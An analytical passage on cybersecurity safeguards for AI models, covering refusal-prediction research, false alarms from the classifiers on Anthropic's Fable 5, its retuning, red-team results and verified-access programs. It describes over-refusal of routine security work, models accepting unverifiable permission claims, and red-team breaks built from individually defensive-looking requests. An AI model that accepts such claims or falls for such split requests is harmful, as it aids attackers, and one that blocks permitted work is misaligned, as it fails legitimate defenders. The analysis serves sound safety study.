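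Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. Classifiers that used only attack-related words and claims of authorization had an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than guessing. Using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, raised it to 0.827. The rarity of attack-related words helps to explain the low score, since a word that appears in 5% of requests can't help to rank the other 95%. By my arithmetic from the published rates, these words alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54, even though refusals are nearly three times as common in requests that contain them.

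The embeddings capture the topic and phrasing of every request, so they can predict refusals that keywords can't account for. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models refuse whatever resembles harmful content. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how closely the refused requests resembled harmful ones.

The evidence from rewriting is weaker than it looks. The researchers rewrote only requests that a model had refused, so the refusal rate could only fall. Models' answers also vary between attempts, so some of these requests might have succeeded unchanged on a second try. The drop amounts to about ten refusals. In the only rewrite shown in the study, the language model changed more than the claim of authorization.

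A program, not human reviewers, identified most of the refusals. It searched the answers for typical phrases, including warnings that something could be misused, so an answer that helped but added a warning could count as a refusal. In a check of 200 answers, the program agreed with human reviewers 80% of the time. It counted 100 refusals where they counted 70; 35 of its 100 were wrong, and it missed five among the other 100 answers. Campbell and colleagues therefore call their refusal rates upper bounds. That may not be true for the full dataset, where the program marked 88% of the answers as helpful. If it missed refusals among those at the same rate as in the check, the misses would roughly cancel the overcount.

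The dataset contains no harmful requests, which is its biggest gap for studying mimicry. A model could be wary of authorization claims in general and still accept some harmful requests because of them. Gao's study of judges, for example, found that small general-purpose models missed many harmful answers presented as educational or defensive.

Newer models show signs of this too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes about 4,100 simulated test sessions that measured, among other things, how readily a model treats a claim of permission it can't verify as verified. Mythos 5.1 did this more than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, and about as much as its own predecessor. The sessions covered many subjects besides security, and the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Still, they show that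 a claim of authorization can sometimes get a model to give help it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic doesn't link this to any correction for false alarms.

### The complaints about Claude Fable 5

Recent Claude models rarely refuse harmless requests on their own. In the same system card, Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01% of sensitive but acceptable requests when Anthropic tested it without its production safeguards. The blocks that security professionals complained about in 2026 came from separate classifiers that screen the model's traffic.

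Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. When its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Security researchers objected within a day. One complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related" (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, TechCrunch). Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that the system had rerouted routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics.

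These complaints are compatible with Anthropic's figure, because the average over all users can be low even when the rate is high for users whose ordinary vocabulary resembles an attack. If 3% of all sessions involved security work and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average would still be below 5%.

Anthropic had expected many of these false alarms. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which amounts to lowering the threshold for blocking.

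A July post from Anthropic sorts security work into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, offer attackers far more than they offer defenders.
- High-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (an authorized attempt to break into a system), are part of many professionals' daily work but imitate an attack.
- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend toward defense.
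- Benign uses include fixing known flaws, analyzing logs and responding to incidents.

The classifiers were meant to block the first two categories completely and much of the third. Anthropic writes that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and under what authorization. It planned to block such work until it could limit access to people it knew to be legitimate. Under this policy, calling a penetration testing request defensive doesn't make it acceptable.

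Lee's examples fall in the benign category, so by Anthropic's policy they were false alarms. The classifiers then became stricter for a while. Researchers at Amazon had found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from finding. The US government responded on June 12 by imposing export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. Before restoring it on July 1, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Training spam filters on padded spam had a similar side effect.

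### What the September retuning changed

Anthropic loosened the safeguards with Fable 5.1 on September 1. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber classifiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that the change addressed a major criticism from developers. One company founder told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

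The 60% reduction reflects a change in policy as well as any improvement in the classifiers' accuracy. Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's safeguards had restricted. Some requests that used to count as correctly blocked therefore became acceptable, and interventions would have fallen even if the classifiers had become no better at telling harm from defense. The announcement doesn't report how much of the reduction came from each change, or how many interventions a typical session had before.

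The new rule is a written exception, but it doesn't depend on how users describe themselves. Fable 5.1 may search for flaws in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but not in compiled binaries, the form that computers run. Anthropic reasons that people who have only the binary are more likely to be attackers. Having the source code of a company's private software is some evidence of a right to inspect it, and attackers can't produce that evidence just by describing themselves differently. Having open-source code is not evidence of this, since anyone can download it. Anthropic accepts the risk of helping attackers find flaws in open-source software because finding flaws also helps defenders fix them, and it still blocks the model from developing exploits.

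According to the system card, the classifiers work in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model, which examines it. The system then uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the traffic. Anthropic built the training data from harmful exchanges, then added imitations of known jailbreaks and attacks generated by automated testers. The system card doesn't describe the harmless examples, so we can't tell whether they form matched pairs with the harmful ones.

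These results are close to a before-and-after comparison, which most of the earlier cases lack. On a sample of purely defensive traffic, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5. On a set of harmful examples, Fable 5.1's classifiers scored at the top of the scale. An automated attacker that could make 400 attempts per task did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5. On these tests, Anthropic reduced false alarms without a measurable loss of protection.

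Two things limit that conclusion. It's hard to find new weaknesses with a test on which a detector already gets a near-perfect score. The attacker's tasks also had openly harmful goals, such as encrypting a victim's files, so they weren't designed to imitate the defensive work that the new classifiers had learned to accept.

Outside testing came closer to that kind of imitation. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 with more than 6,500 requests and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic found that one was permitted work and that the other ten relied on requests that individually looked defensive or educational. None of them produced a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the real objective. Anthropic's policy also allows the requests that were accepted. No trusted phrase had outweighed evidence of harm,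 because each request contained little such evidence, so reading individual requests better would not have solved this.

Two other testers found less. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for two of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones.

Anthropic had made a similar correction to its biology classifier in August. The company says it revised the classifier's written rules, created new training data from them and retrained it, which led to 85% fewer interventions on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. It checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

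Complaints about the cyber classifiers continued after the retuning. *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a November 19 blog post that received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News. A developer had asked Claude Code to look for simple vulnerabilities in their own project. Claude found one that took a single line to fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The developer finished the job with GLM 5.3, an openly available model.

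This is one person's account, and the developer didn't name the Claude model involved, so we can't tell from it how common such blocks were after September. But Anthropic's usage policy allows people to test systems they own, and as Cornelißen points out, a filter can't determine who owns a project.

### Verifying the person

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer a way around this limit by checking who the user is. OpenAI started first, with a pilot in February. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026), which describes the pilot, gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone who wants to repair the code or break into it.

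Individuals who want access show a government ID and go through the kind of identity checks that banks use. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI also considers other signals, such as the condition of the user's device. Approved users then get fewer refusals from the classifiers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May:

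1. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards.
2. Verified defenders get the same model with fewer blocks on work such as malware analysis and testing whether a repair works.
3. A smaller group gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helps with authorized penetration testing, under stronger checks and monitoring.

OpenAI illustrates the difference by sending the same request at different access levels. A user with an ordinary account who asks for a demonstration of a published vulnerability gets a refusal or a safer alternative, while a verified user gets the demonstration. The requests are identical, so wording does not explain the different responses. Safeguards still block verified defenders from activities such as stealing passwords, deploying malware or exploiting other people's systems.

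Anthropic's program grew out of a narrower one. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model to a small group of organizations that protect critical software (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Other professionals could apply to a separate program with a single level of access to less capable models. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers (Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access). A red team plays the attacker in a security test. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.1, and the requirements rise with the level of access. For the highest tier, Anthropic reviews each organization together with the US government.

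Approval relaxes the classifiers, but Anthropic's usage policy still applies and the company can narrow or withdraw access. Users without approval can still review code, fix known problems and sort through security alerts, but classifiers may interrupt their malware analysis, according to the program's description. The July post listed taking malware apart to see how it works as a benign use, so the program partly makes up for false alarms that the classifiers were not supposed to raise.

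### What verification adds and what it costs

Like the source labels that the detector Sheltron accepts, verified status is a trusted cue that an attacker can't add by typing.

The gain is easiest to see when many people send the same text. Suppose again that *N* people send it and a share *q* intend harm. The company verifies a share *a* of the legitimate senders and, by mistake, a share *b* of the malicious ones. If it answers verified senders and blocks everyone else, then

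$$\text{false alarms} = N(1-q)(1-a), \qquad \text{harmful requests let through} = Nqb$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 senders, 20 of them malicious, suppose that verification covers 60% of the legitimate senders and 10% of the malicious ones. Blocking every unverified sender then causes 392 false alarms and lets two harmful requests through. A guard that flagged requests at random would have to turn away 882 legitimate senders to let through as few harmful requests.

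Those percentages are invented. In describing its program, neither company says how many legitimate applicants it rejects, how often it still blocks verified users, or how many verified accounts it has found being misused. In the formula, excluding legitimate defenders lowers *a*, while stolen accounts and dishonest professionals raise *b*.

Verified access excludes some groups more than others. Anthropic admits individuals only to the lowest tier, and only on a paid plan, so independent researchers can't get Red Team Access however good their record is. It may turn down organizations whose identity it can't confirm or whose governments might force them to share access, and it is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Companies that sell security software can't yet build their approved access into products for customers.

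Some eligible defenders may decide not to apply. Cornelißen reports that individuals have to show official photo ID and may also have to take a live selfie. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organizations. A security review can list a company's unfixed weaknesses, and the company might not want a supplier to keep that list. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, which is too slow for someone whose systems are already under attack.

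Campbell and colleagues note that attackers can turn to models without such safeguards. The developer in November did the same for a legitimate purpose. The restrictions still have some use, since the strongest models can do things that openly available ones can't, but blocking routine work hinders defenders more than attackers.

Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. Since September 1, OpenAI has required individual members to sign in with a passkey stored on a physical device, and Biometric Update reports that members without one return to ordinary access. The secret part of the passkey stays on the device, so a thief can't capture it with a fake login page or get in with a stolen password. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant sign-in for Defense Access and stop accepting API keys, the codes that let software use an account. Until then, those keys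 expire every seven days. These measures make theft much harder, but they don't help if an intruder controls a computer where the user is already signed in, or if the user knowingly shares access.

Even a perfectly secure account shows only who is making a request. A qualified tester can attack a system without its owner's permission, and an employee can misuse an employer's access. OpenAI writes that wider access will require more confidence about who users are, which systems they are targeting and whether they have authorization. For the last two, which an identity check can't establish, both companies continue to rely on classifiers and on monitoring after the fact, so the content of a request still matters once its sender is known.
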